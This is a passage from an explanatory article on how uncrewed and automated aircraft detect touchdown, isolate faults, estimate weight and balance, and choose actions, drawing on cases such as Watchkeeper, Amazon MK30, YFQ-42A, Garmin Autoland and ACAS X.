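The opposite error occurred on 13 June 2018, when the computer on a Watchkeeper, WK050, failed to detect that the aircraft had landed. WK050 touched down beyond its planned point at West Wales Airport and veered to the right. As it neared the end of the runway, the computer abandoned the landing and applied power, and the aircraft climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 40 feet. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point, less than a mile from a school that was holding its sports day.

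The Ministry of Defence (2019) report, released with redactions after a freedom of information request, concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident" (quoted in the BBC's *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*). If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its climb and could have attempted another landing. A very gentle touchdown might not push G above 7, but the published accounts don't establish whether that happened here.

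WK050 supports the assumption that a late judgement is less harmful than a false one. The computer missed the landing, but the aircraft was climbing and still had a safe option until the pilot stopped its engine.

### Amazon's two shutdowns in four minutes

Amazon's MK30 is a delivery drone with six propellers that takes off vertically and then cruises like an aeroplane. On 16 December 2024, one dropped a package at a dummy house on Amazon's test range in Oregon, flew back to its pad and began to land. It cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet, a fall of about four seconds. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet.

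*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation published in Claims Journal, attributes both crashes to false readings from lidar, a sensor that measures height with laser pulses. The readings caused the software to register the drones as landed. A software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, according to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed.

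Whether it rained is disputed. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the probable cause, "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which doesn't mention rain or lidar. The NTSB also said that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down", as quoted by DroneDJ (2025). The software change and the false touchdown are therefore well supported, but rain's role is uncertain. Either way, the two drones failed within four minutes of each other, which strongly suggests a shared cause.

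The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs called squat switches, which the ground pushed in on landing. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing when two of three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It hasn't explained why, but the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, whereas Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens.

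Three people told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than the MK27.

The MK30 may well be safer overall, but if the account of the vote is right, one false lidar reading could not have stopped an MK27's motors while both switches were working. Kudrna said Amazon now used multiple sensor inputs so that an errant lidar reading could not cause an accident, which suggests that one could before. The FAA approved the changes in March 2025.

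Later MK30 accidents raise different questions, about how the drone detects obstacles, and don't show whether Amazon has fixed its touchdown test. In February 2025, one drone was damaged in a collision during a test in which Amazon had placed a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone overhead, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). In October, two hit the same crane within minutes of each other, and NTSB Reports lists an MK30 accident at Tolleson, Arizona, on the first of that month. Another later clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas.

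### What an adequate touchdown test needs

A touchdown test has to count evidence against a landing as well as evidence for one. For WK006 and the two MK30s, an independent height reading would have been enough to prevent the false landing. Air pressure at 217 feet is about 800 pascals lower than at the ground, and weather rarely changes it by a tenth of that during a short delivery flight. A drone that recorded the pressure at its pad before take-off could therefore detect that it was still far above the ground. WK006 had both barometric and satellite heights available, but it didn't compare its laser readings with either before opening the window.

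Height measurements would have helped WK031 much less. At 10 to 15 feet, the error in a satellite or pressure height can be as large as the height itself, so the controller needs evidence that the aircraft has touched the ground. Switches detect contact directly, but they break, as they did on the Hermes 450. They can also fail together. If mud jammed both of the MK27's switches in the pressed position, they would outvote a working lidar, just as two frozen vanes can outvote a good one. Switches are most useful alongside sensors that fail for other reasons.

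A drone that hovers on its propellers can also test whether it is on the ground by reducing its thrust slightly. If it cuts thrust by 10 percent in the air, its accelerometer reads about 0.9 g, because only the propellers hold it up. On the ground the reading stays at 1 g, because the ground supports the rest of the weight. If the drone is flying, a half-second test loses it only about 12 centimetres of height. This wouldn't work for Watchkeeper, because it has a wing to hold it up, but a sensor that detects whether its wheels are turning could help show whether it has touched down.

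The controller should also repeat the test just before it acts. WK006 acted on a 57-second-old judgement that it had touched down, although it had since rejected the sensors on which that judgement was based. If it had discarded the judgement when it rejected the sensors, the aircraft would probably have survived, even with master override selected. An override that cancels aborts shouldn't also make the controller more likely to register a false touchdown, because crews will tend to use it in bad weather, when the sensors are least reliable.

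A stricter test will make the controller miss more real landings, so it also needs a safe response when the evidence remains unclear. A drone on its pad can simply keep its propellers turning slowly until more evidence arrives. A winged aircraft running out of runway has less time, and climbing away is usually the right choice if it still has enough speed and runway. The crew need to know that the aircraft is doing this, or they may cut the engine, as WK050's pilot did.

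## Detecting faults and working out what the aircraft can still do

A controller that knows the aircraft's speed and phase of flight can still choose the wrong action if a fault has changed how the aircraft responds. To avoid this, the controller must make three separate judgements: whether something is wrong (detection), which part is at fault (isolation), and what the aircraft can still do (capability estimation). It can succeed at one and fail at the next. If the cargo aeroplane's flaps jam, for example, the controller can easily detect that they haven't followed their command, but it also needs to work out the new stall speed.

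### How large a residual counts as a fault

Most detectors work on residuals like those in the Kalman filter. Even a healthy sensor produces small residuals because of noise, so the detector raises an alarm only above a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold at three times σ, the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a healthy sensor exceeds three sigma only 0.27 percent of the time. But a sensor that reports 50 times a second produces 180,000 samples an hour:

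180,000 × 0.0027 = 486 false alarms an hour

If the sensor really fails once in 10,000 hours, that is almost five million false alarms for each real failure.

A common remedy is to wait for five samples in a row above the threshold. If the noise in each sample is independent, the rate becomes

180,000 × 0.0027⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁸

or about 3 false alarms in 100 million hours.

Requiring five consecutive samples over the threshold delays detection, and the delay depends heavily on the size of the fault. A fault that shifts the residual by 10σ sets off the alarm in five samples, or a tenth of a second. A shift of 3σ puts each sample over the threshold about half the time, so it takes 62 samples on average, or 1.2 seconds, to get five in a row. With a shift of 2σ, the average wait is almost four minutes, and the cargo aeroplane was only fifty seconds from touchdown. A detector that adds up residuals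 over time finds small, steady shifts much sooner, but it also adds up errors in the model, which are often steady too.

Noise is rarely independent from one sample to the next, because a gust or a vibration pushes several samples the same way. Suppose that after one sample exceeds the threshold, the next does so 90 percent of the time. The 486 samples then arrive in about 49 bursts an hour, two thirds of which last at least five samples. The five-in-a-row rule gives about 32 false alarms an hour, more than a billion times the rate calculated for independent noise. Engineers therefore need to measure the noise in real flight, including turbulence, before they rely on a threshold.

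### Finding the part at fault

A single residual rarely identifies the faulty part. If the measured airspeed is higher than the model predicts, the speed sensor may be wrong, or the engine may be producing more thrust than it should. The controller can tell such faults apart by running several models in parallel, each built to represent a different fault, and checking which one best predicts the aircraft's motion.

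Suppose a certain elevator movement should pitch the aircraft at 4 degrees per second if the elevator is healthy, 2 if it has lost half its effect, and 0 if it has jammed. The controller updates the probability p of each model i using

p_i ∝ p_i × exp(−r_i² / 2σ²)

where r_i is that model's residual, and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Say the healthy model starts at 99.8 percent and each fault at 0.1 percent, and σ is 0.5 degrees per second. The gyroscope reads 2.2. The half-effective elevator fits this far better, but such faults are rare, so its probability rises only to 38 percent. A second reading of 2.2 raises it to 99.7 percent.

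The bank contains only the faults that its designers listed. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the least bad model can look almost certain when an unlisted fault occurs, so the controller should also check that the most probable model's residual is small. The method needs the aircraft to manoeuvre. When the elevator is still, all three models predict the same pitch rate, so the controller may have to move the elevator deliberately to find out which model is right.

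Learned anomaly detectors don't need a list of faults. Engineers typically train a neural network on recordings of normal flights to compress the sensor readings into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The network reconstructs familiar combinations of readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error works as a residual. It can reveal a fault nobody foresaw, but it also rises in harmless conditions that were missing from the training flights, and it doesn't identify the broken part. To show with 95 percent confidence that an alarm threshold produces false alarms less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 fault-free flight hours without a false alarm.

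Some sets of sensors provide too little information for any algorithm to isolate certain faults. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, looked for these limits in simulated data from 99 jet engines over 7,473 flights. They tried to estimate ten health parameters, two for each of five engine components, from the average cruise readings of 13 sensors. For each parameter, they tested all 286 combinations of three sensors. An estimate passed if it followed the true parameter closely enough and stayed small when the fault was on the engine's other shaft. Six parameters had an estimate that passed, three of them only marginally. No combination of three sensors could isolate a fault in the fan or the low-pressure compressor.

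When the researchers left the fan faults out of training, the typical error in the engine's predicted remaining life was about 20 flights, compared with 10 to 13 for most other faults. The predictions overestimated how long the engine would last.

The method produces one estimate per flight, so it is more useful for planning maintenance than for raising an alarm in the air. Its scores are correlations, which don't show how often it detects faults or raises false alarms. The data would also be a poor basis for a false-alarm rate, because every simulated engine eventually fails, whereas most real ones are healthy. For real aircraft, Henry and colleagues cite an estimate that maintenance crews find no fault after roughly one in six of the warnings they investigate.

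### WK042: a known fault and no fallback

Watchkeeper WK042 crashed into Cardigan Bay on 3 February 2017, during a trial of its de-icing system. Its computer had been reporting air-data faults on and off for 18 minutes. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018) concluded that the most likely cause was a stall, because the flight software was using a false airspeed. Water had very probably blocked the aircraft's pitot tubes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. Ice had not built up on the aircraft.

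A blocked tube traps air at its old pressure. If the aircraft climbs, the surrounding pressure falls, the difference between the two pressures grows, and the calculated airspeed rises. At WK042's height, a climb of 30 metres would make a steady 60 knots read as 76. The software responds by raising the nose and reducing power, which can make the aircraft climb further and the reading rise again. When the blockage clears or the computer rejects the reading, the calculated airspeed suddenly drops, so the software lowers the nose and opens the throttle. WK042 pitched up and down in this way about every 27 seconds.

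The aircraft had a residual check. Each of its two pitot probes fed two measuring units, so the computer received four pressure readings. The computer compared these with each other and with a reference value calculated from throttle position, pitch angle, engine speed and air density. It rejected readings that differed too much and averaged the rest. If it rejected every angle-of-attack reading, it could use an estimate instead. It had no such substitute for airspeed, and used the reference value only to check the pressure readings.

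The designers had considered it highly improbable that both probes would block at once. The probes had different designs but, like the Lufthansa vanes, were exposed to the same weather.

As a final safeguard, the software opens the throttle and limits the pitch angle when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high. These protective manoeuvres relied on the same false data. The software performed 34 of them in ten minutes, some of them unnecessarily. In the final oscillation, the aircraft was below its stall speed, but the false airspeed reading was well above it, so the software did not intervene.

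Isolating the fault was difficult even afterwards. The recorded wind had changed from 37 to 53 knots and swung through 73 degrees in 27 seconds, so the companies behind the design first suspected that a gust had damaged the left tail surface. But investigators found no sign of such a change on weather radar. The aircraft's computer calculates wind partly from airspeed, so the false airspeed had made the recorded wind wrong too. The inquiry still found it highly likely that the left tail surface stuck or was damaged in the last few minutes, and it could not rule out that this contributed to the loss of control. Nobody recovered the computer, which might have settled the matter.

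The inquiry also found that Thales did not fully understand the rejection logic. On a flight in January 2016, the computer had kept readings that it should have rejected according to Thales's own description of the logic. The software contained extra conditions that Thales did not know about.

### WK043: a backup still in ground mode

WK043 crashed into the same bay seven weeks later for a different reason. At 10:55 on 24 March 2017, the monitor in its control computer switched from Side A to the backup, Side B. But Side B was still in standby, the mode used on the ground, and sent no commands to keep the aircraft level. The operators lost contact within two minutes. The Defence Safety Authority identified the switch to Side B while it was in standby as the cause of the crash.

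Side B had no connection to either of the aircraft's two radio links, so it never received the take-off command that would have ended standby. It still had evidence that the aircraft was flying. On an earlier WK043 flight with the same fault, both sides recorded the same climb and descent while Side B remained in standby throughout.

The monitor checked only for a "stay alive" signal, a regular pulse that shows a computer is running. Side B was running, so the monitor didn't select the reversionary mode, which would at least have tried to fly straight and level.

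Warning codes 644 and 649, one for each missing connection, had appeared before take-off, and the crew regarded them as normal. Of 80 flights with full data, 39 had shown at least one of the codes. The backup, Side B, stayed in standby and was unusable on 25 of those 39 flights (64 percent), including every flight that showed both codes. A 2014 reply to a fault report had advised that either code was acceptable, but it did not explicitly cover both appearing together. Under a 2013 maintenance procedure, technicians were to replace two units if the codes persisted, but the inquiry found no evidence that staff at West Wales Airport knew about the procedure or followed it.

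The routine seemed safe because flying without a backup causes no trouble until the main computer fails. Suppose each side fails on one flight in 10,000. With two working sides, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. If Side B is unusable on 25 flights out of 80, the chance rises about 3,000-fold, to about 3 in 100,000.

The inquiry could not confirm why Side A failed, but found that a fuse or capacitor was more likely than not the cause. The engine speed readings had also been jumping between 0 and 12,000 revolutions per minute, beyond what the engine could physically produce. Investigators did not establish what caused the jumps or whether they were linked to the computer failure.

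### Weight, balance and damage

A wrong figure for the aircraft's weight can be as dangerous as a broken part, because the flight envelope depends on it. Stall speed rises with the square root of weight, so if the cargo aeroplane is 20 percent heavier than its computer's figure, it stalls at 66 knots instead of 60. The most lift the wing can produce, as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, is

n_max = (V / V_s)²

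where V is the airspeed and V_s is the stall speed. At 78 knots, this gives 1.69 g for the lighter aircraft and 1.41 g for the heavier one. A limiter that used the lower weight would allow a 1.6 g pull, and the aircraft would stall.

The right control gains depend on where the aircraft's centre of gravity is. When a gust raises the nose of a stable aircraft, the extra lift acts at the neutral point, behind the centre of gravity, and pushes the nose back down. If the centre of gravity moves backwards, this correction weakens and the same elevator movement pitches the aircraft further. A gain that was right before take-off may then make the aircraft overshoot.

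The controller can calculate weight by subtracting the fuel burned from the loaded weight, but an error in the loaded weight will last for the whole flight. It can also estimate weight from the lift the wing is producing, but lift varies with the square of airspeed, so an airspeed reading that is 5 percent too high makes the aircraft seem about 10 percent heavier than it is.

Damage can create limits that weren't there before. Suppose the cargo aeroplane loses part of one wing and needs 8 degrees of aileron, the wing surface that controls roll, to stay level at 120 knots. The total lift still has to equal the weight, so the imbalance between the wings stays about the same as the aircraft slows, but the ailerons lose force with the square of speed. The deflection needed is

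δ_a = 8 × (120 / V)²

If the ailerons can move only 20 degrees, they reach their limit at 76 knots. The normal approach speed of 78 knots would leave almost no aileron travel to counter a gust, even if the wing could still fly at 60 knots. The controller can calculate this speed limit in cruise, without slowing down. It should add a margin, because the formula becomes less accurate near the stall. An adaptive controller can retune its gains after such damage, but it cannot increase how far the ailerons move.

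### The YFQ-42A crash of April 2026

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds to fly alongside crewed fighters in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. One crashed on 6 April 2026, soon after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued that day, gave no cause. Test flights resumed on 21 May after a joint review with the Air Force and a software change. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft".

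General Atomics' president, David Alexander, gave more detail in an interview for *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). The company's standard autopilot has flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but on drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A's new autopilot, which Trimble describes as "non-linear inversion", is designed for fighter-like turns and has flown only about 43 times. It also has to scale its command limits with speed, which Alexander said "gets really complicated".

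An inversion controller takes the equations for how the aircraft responds to its controls and solves them backwards. For pitch, a simplified equation is

I q̇ = m δ − L s

Here q̇ is the pitch acceleration, I is the aircraft's resistance to it, and m is the turning force from each degree of elevator δ. L is the lift beyond what level flight needs, and s is the distance from the centre of gravity back to the neutral point. To get a desired pitch acceleration q̇_c, the controller solves for the elevator:

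δ = (I q̇_c + L ŝ) / m

where ŝ is its own figure for s. Putting this back into the first equation gives

q̇ = q̇_c + L (ŝ − s) / I

If ŝ is correct, the aircraft does exactly what the controller commands. An imaginary 3-tonne jet in a 2 g pull might have L at about 30,000 newtons and I at 12,000 kg m². If its centre of gravity is 20 centimetres further back than the computer's figure, the nose accelerates upwards by an extra 29 degrees per second every second. That increases the lift, which increases the error. Gyroscope feedback opposes this and may be enough to control the aircraft if the mistake is small. But an inversion controller depends more directly on weight and balance than one with cautious fixed gains, so a miscalculation could plausibly destroy an otherwise healthy aircraft.

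No published evidence suggests that machine learning caused the crash. Inversion is a conventional method based on equations that engineers derive. They can combine it with a neural network, but neither the company nor the Air Force has mentioned one in the autopilot. The stated cause concerns the autopilot. The aircraft's "AI pilot" is separate software from Shield AI and Collins Aerospace that chooses manoeuvres for the autopilot to fly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026).

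The company and the Air Force have not disclosed how large the error was, or whether the computer put the centre of gravity too far forward or too far back. They also have not said whether the autopilot had wrong loading data or miscalculated from correct data, or what the software fix changed. These details matter for prevention because a check on the loading data would catch a bad input, but only tests across many combinations of fuel and payload would be likely to find a bad formula.

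A controller can independently check the aircraft's weight during the takeoff run. At a given thrust, an aircraft 10 percent heavier than expected accelerates about 10 percent more slowly than expected, and the amount of elevator needed to lift the nose gives some evidence about balance. It isn't known whether the YFQ-42A had a check like this. Once airborne, it had very little height or time to diagnose the problem.

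Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme for the Air Force, defended accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" in a statement to Defense One (2026). That is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, as long as nobody treats a short test record as strong evidence of safety. Even after 43 flights without a crash, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the crash rate would have been almost 7 percent per flight.

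The Air Force has since ordered the aircraft into production. It has also fired an AIM-120 missile from the YFQ-42A's internal weapons bay (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). An AIM-120 weighs roughly 150 kilograms, so launching one abruptly changes the aircraft's weight and may change its balance. The successful shot is encouraging, but it tested only one such change.

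## Choosing an action from the assessed state

A controller that has correctly judged the aircraft's motion, phase of flight and capability must then choose an action. Engineers can write a fixed rule for each situation, have the controller compare several plans and pick the least risky, or compute the best action for every possible state before the flight. Researchers have also begun using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose the action.

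### Fixed rules on a NASA drone

A fixed rule pairs a condition with an action. For example, most small drones return to their launch point if they lose their radio link. Rules need very little computing power, and engineers can test each one separately. But two rules can require different actions at the same moment, so the controller also needs an order of priority.

NASA's Langley Research Center tested this kind of controller on an eight-motor drone. It ran on computers separate from the drone's commercial autopilot and acted by changing the autopilot's flight mode. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, list its main rules:

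| Hazard | Action | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Land immediately | 1 |
| Less than 200 seconds of battery left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Obstacle within 50 feet | Hover | 3 |
| Possible loss of control | Depends on the risk to people below | Depends on the action |

The last rule needs two estimates, which *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues) describes in detail. The controller first estimates the likelihood of losing control, using a network of conditional probabilities that takes in the wind and the health of the motors, battery and autopilot. It also predicts where the drone would fall and estimates the probability that the drone would seriously injure or kill someone there. It then looks up both numbers in a four-by-four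 table.

On a flight in March 2022, the likelihood of losing control was 10 percent and the casualty probability was 31 percent, so the table's recommended action was to return to the launch point. Shortly afterwards, the simulated population density had doubled, but a building's roof would have shielded the people inside, so the casualty probability fell to zero and the recommended action was to continue the flight.

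The table is so coarse that it can put risks in the wrong order. If the likelihood of losing control is 49 percent and the casualty probability is 24 percent, the overall chance of a casualty is about 12 percent, and the table recommends no action. If the numbers are 1 percent and 25 percent, the overall chance is 0.25 percent, but it recommends sending the drone back. Multiplying the two estimates would order these cases correctly, but it would also make the decision depend more on the exact likelihood of losing control, which was based partly on probabilities that NASA's experts had set by judgement.

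The team ran 92 simulated cases through the risk model, found a design error on the first pass, and fixed it. On 61 flights the controller only logged the actions it would have taken. On another 54 it could command the autopilot. On one of those 54 flights, it hovered twice near buildings, then headed for the landing point when it detected a crowd below. It then began to land immediately over a denser crowd between two buildings. On another flight it responded correctly to six hazards, including a low battery.

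The buildings and crowds were virtual, the high wind was a number entered before take-off, and a pilot flew the drone on to the next hazard after each response. The flights therefore show that the controller quickly picked the action its rules prescribed, but not that the action would have reduced harm. In the landing between the buildings, for example, the danger was that the drone might fall on a crowd, and the controller responded by descending nearby. A powered descent is gentler than a fall, but flying a little further first might have been safer than either, and the rules included no way to compare these options.

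### Comparing plans by their risk

A controller can make this kind of comparison by estimating the risk of each plan. Suppose the cargo aeroplane develops a fault in cruise. Airfield A is 10 minutes away, but its runway is short and the chance of losing the aircraft on landing is 2 percent. Airfield B is 25 minutes away and has a landing risk of 0.2 percent. If λ is the chance per minute that the fault destroys the aircraft in flight, then for small values of λ

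risk of A = 10λ + 2%

risk of B = 25λ + 0.2%

The two are equal when 15λ = 1.8%, or λ = 0.12% per minute. B is better below that rate, and A is better above it.

No sensor measures λ, so the choice depends on the fault assessment. Suppose the oil pressure reads low. If the engine is leaking oil, λ might be 0.5 percent per minute, which makes the total risk 7 percent for A and 12.7 percent for B. If only the sensor has failed, λ might be 0.01 percent per minute, and the risks are 2.1 percent for A and 0.45 percent for B. When these risks are weighted by the probability of each explanation, B is better only if the probability of a leak is below about 22 percent. At a probability of 40 percent, a controller that acted only on the most likely explanation would assume a bad sensor and fly to B, at a risk of 5.4 percent instead of 4.1 percent for A.

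The fault also affects the landing risks. With its flaps jammed, the cargo aeroplane has to land about 15 percent faster to keep the same margin above the stall. Landing distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the aeroplane needs about a third more runway. The extra distance might rule out A, however urgent the fault.

A real planner compares more sites and accounts for more risks. Ancel and colleagues cite one that checks which landing sites a damaged aircraft can reach, then minimises a penalty based on population, air traffic and distance. Writing the formula is usually easier than choosing λ, and a planner with the wrong λ can choose the wrong airfield.

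### Garmin Autoland and its first emergency

Garmin's Autoland makes a diversion decision like this when the pilot can't. Anyone aboard can start it by pressing a button, and the Epic E1000 AX has several around the cabin (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). Autoland can also start automatically if it detects a loss of cabin pressure or determines that the pilot is incapacitated. It then picks an airport, tells air traffic control, flies there and lands. After landing, it shuts down the engines so that rescuers can approach safely (Bristol Ground School, *Autoland in Practice*).

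Garmin has said that Autoland chooses a runway based on weather, terrain, fuel, runway length and other factors. How it weighs them doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it would choose airfield A or B, or whether a worsening fault would change its choice.

The first emergency use of Autoland was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, and suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland and a related emergency descent mode engaged automatically because the cabin altitude (the height at which the outside air pressure matches the cabin's) had exceeded a safe level. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

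On the way, the system announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and gave controllers a runway and a time of arrival, though both pilots were conscious. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes Chris Townsley, chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, saying the pilots "consciously elected" to use the tools they had. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. Townsley also described the system as all-or-nothing. The pilots monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

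Autoland had evidently treated low cabin pressure as a sign that the crew was incapacitated. That is sensible, because a pilot without oxygen at 23,000 feet has only a few minutes of useful consciousness. But pilots wearing oxygen masks can remain alert when cabin pressure is low. The aircraft still did something safe, and starting Autoland too early is far less dangerous than starting it too late. The false announcement was a separate error, which the system could have avoided by reporting the pressure failure that had triggered Autoland.

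The landing shows little about how well Autoland chooses an airport, because the crew were already heading for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Crew 'Consciously' Let System Take Over*. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that it was investigating. The NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published findings since, so the explanation rests mainly on the operator's account.

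Autoland's success in the one recorded emergency is encouraging, but a single success is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5 percent, so most of the evidence that Autoland works has to come from its certification tests.

### Markov decision processes

Sometimes the controller should gather more information before choosing a destination. Suppose the controller with the oil-pressure warning could circle for two minutes while it tested whether the leak was real. If the chance of a leak is 22 percent, flying straight to either airfield carries a risk of about 3.2 percent. Circling first adds 1 percentage point of risk if there is a leak and almost nothing if there isn't, but the controller can then pick the right airfield. The average risk falls to about 2.1 percent. To find this option, the controller has to plan how it will respond to what it learns.

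The standard way to describe such problems is a Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states s
- a set of actions a
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the aircraft got there. The aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost. Dynamic programming does this by working backwards from the end:

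V_n(s) = min_a [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{n−1}(s′) ]

V_n(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with n steps left, and the sum runs over every possible next state. The best action in each state is the one that gives the minimum.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

The best-known use of this method in aviation is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the FAA. Its predecessor, TCAS, is compulsory on large passenger aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. TCAS follows a set of rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other, it models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It then picks the direction that gives more separation.

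Pilots don't always respond as TCAS assumes. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one pilot followed a controller's instructions to descend, although TCAS had instructed him to climb. The other pilot followed a TCAS instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. Telling the second aircraft to climb instead would have prevented the collision, but TCAS's rules did not allow that reversal. Engineers later changed the rules to cover this situation. By then TCAS had become hard to modify, partly because it contained rules "whose justification has been lost", according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010).

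*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how ACAS X replaces the rules with a Markov decision process. The process has up to 10 million states, which describe the positions and velocities of the two aircraft. The available actions are to give no advisory or to give one such as "do not climb", "level off" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". A near mid-air collision carries a very large penalty and an advisory carries a small one. There are extra penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent.

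A much smaller, invented version shows how the calculation works. The aircraft's height relative to the other aircraft is measured in blocks, and time is measured in steps. In each step with no advisory, the aircraft has a 50 percent chance of staying at the same relative height, a 25 percent chance of drifting up one block, and a 25 percent chance of drifting down one block. A climb advisory raises it by one block 80 percent of the time, by two blocks 10 percent of the time, and not at all the other 10 percent. A descend advisory lowers it by the same amounts with the same probabilities. Each step with an advisory adds a penalty of 10, and being level with the other aircraft at the end adds a penalty of 1,000.

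If the aircraft are level with one step left, giving no advisory costs 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 on average. A climb costs 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110, so it is much better. Repeating this for every state and working backwards gives the lowest costs and best actions:

| Steps left | Level | One block apart | Two blocks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, climb or descend | 10, move away | 0, no advisory |
| 2 | 29, climb or descend | 11, move away | 2.5, no advisory |
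| 3 | 20, no advisory | 13.1, move away | 4, no advisory |

Surprisingly, the policy waits when the aircraft are level with three steps left, even though it gives an advisory when they are one block apart. A climb has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.8 × 11 + 0.1 × 29 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 21.95, while waiting has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 29 + 0.5 × 11 = 20. Waiting is better because half the time the aircraft will drift to one side, and sending it further that way will then carry a lower penalty.

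When Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted a simplified version of the ACAS X policy, it showed the same brief wait before alerting. Nobody had written a rule for this wait, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Waiting briefly avoids unnecessary alerts and advisories that the system would later have to reverse.

The full calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system looks up actions in this table instead of planning. Once a second, it uses the latest measurements to estimate how likely each state is, then uses those probabilities to find the best action. Engineers can change its behaviour by loading a new table, without rewriting the code.

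In simulations, TCAS reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision to 9.0 percent of what it would have been with no system, and ACAS X reduced it to 4.8 percent. ACAS X also gave fewer needless advisories. For two aircraft flying level 500 feet apart, which is normal and legal in visual conditions, it gave 18,598 advisories, compared with 42,079 from TCAS.

ACAS X did worse than TCAS when aircraft were approaching closely spaced parallel runways, giving 10,363 advisories compared with 7,580 for TCAS. The model used to compute the table didn't include parallel approaches, so ACAS X overestimated the threat between two aircraft on safe, planned paths. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for a given model and set of costs, but people have to choose both. The developers went through six rounds of testing and adjustment, partly to make the advice acceptable to pilots.

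ACAS X now has versions for large drones, small drones and helicopters, according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*. The table in the 2012 design was calculated from a model of the airspace rather than learned through training, although that page describes the technology as machine learning. Researchers have separately trained neural networks to imitate a drone version of the table, because a network uses less memory.

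A table works for collision avoidance because a few variables describe the problem. Five variables with 25 values each give about 10 million states, and eight give more than 150 billion. A whole flight, including weather, faults and fuel, has far too many states for a table. Engineers can simplify the problem, search only the plans that look promising, or use reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation.

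### Language models as decision makers

A language model reads a description of the situation and replies with an action. It doesn't need a list of states or costs, so in principle it can handle an emergency that nobody planned for. However, engineers have to infer its trade-offs from tests, because they can't read them off directly like the 0.12 percent threshold in the diversion example.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated cockpit on 73 emergencies, such as engine failures and electrical fires, in two types of light aircraft. The models read instruments and set switches while an imaginary human pilot flew the aircraft. A run succeeded only if the model achieved every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking any of its safety rules. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of runs, and the worst in 12.3 percent. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded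 in all three attempts on only 53 percent of the emergencies.

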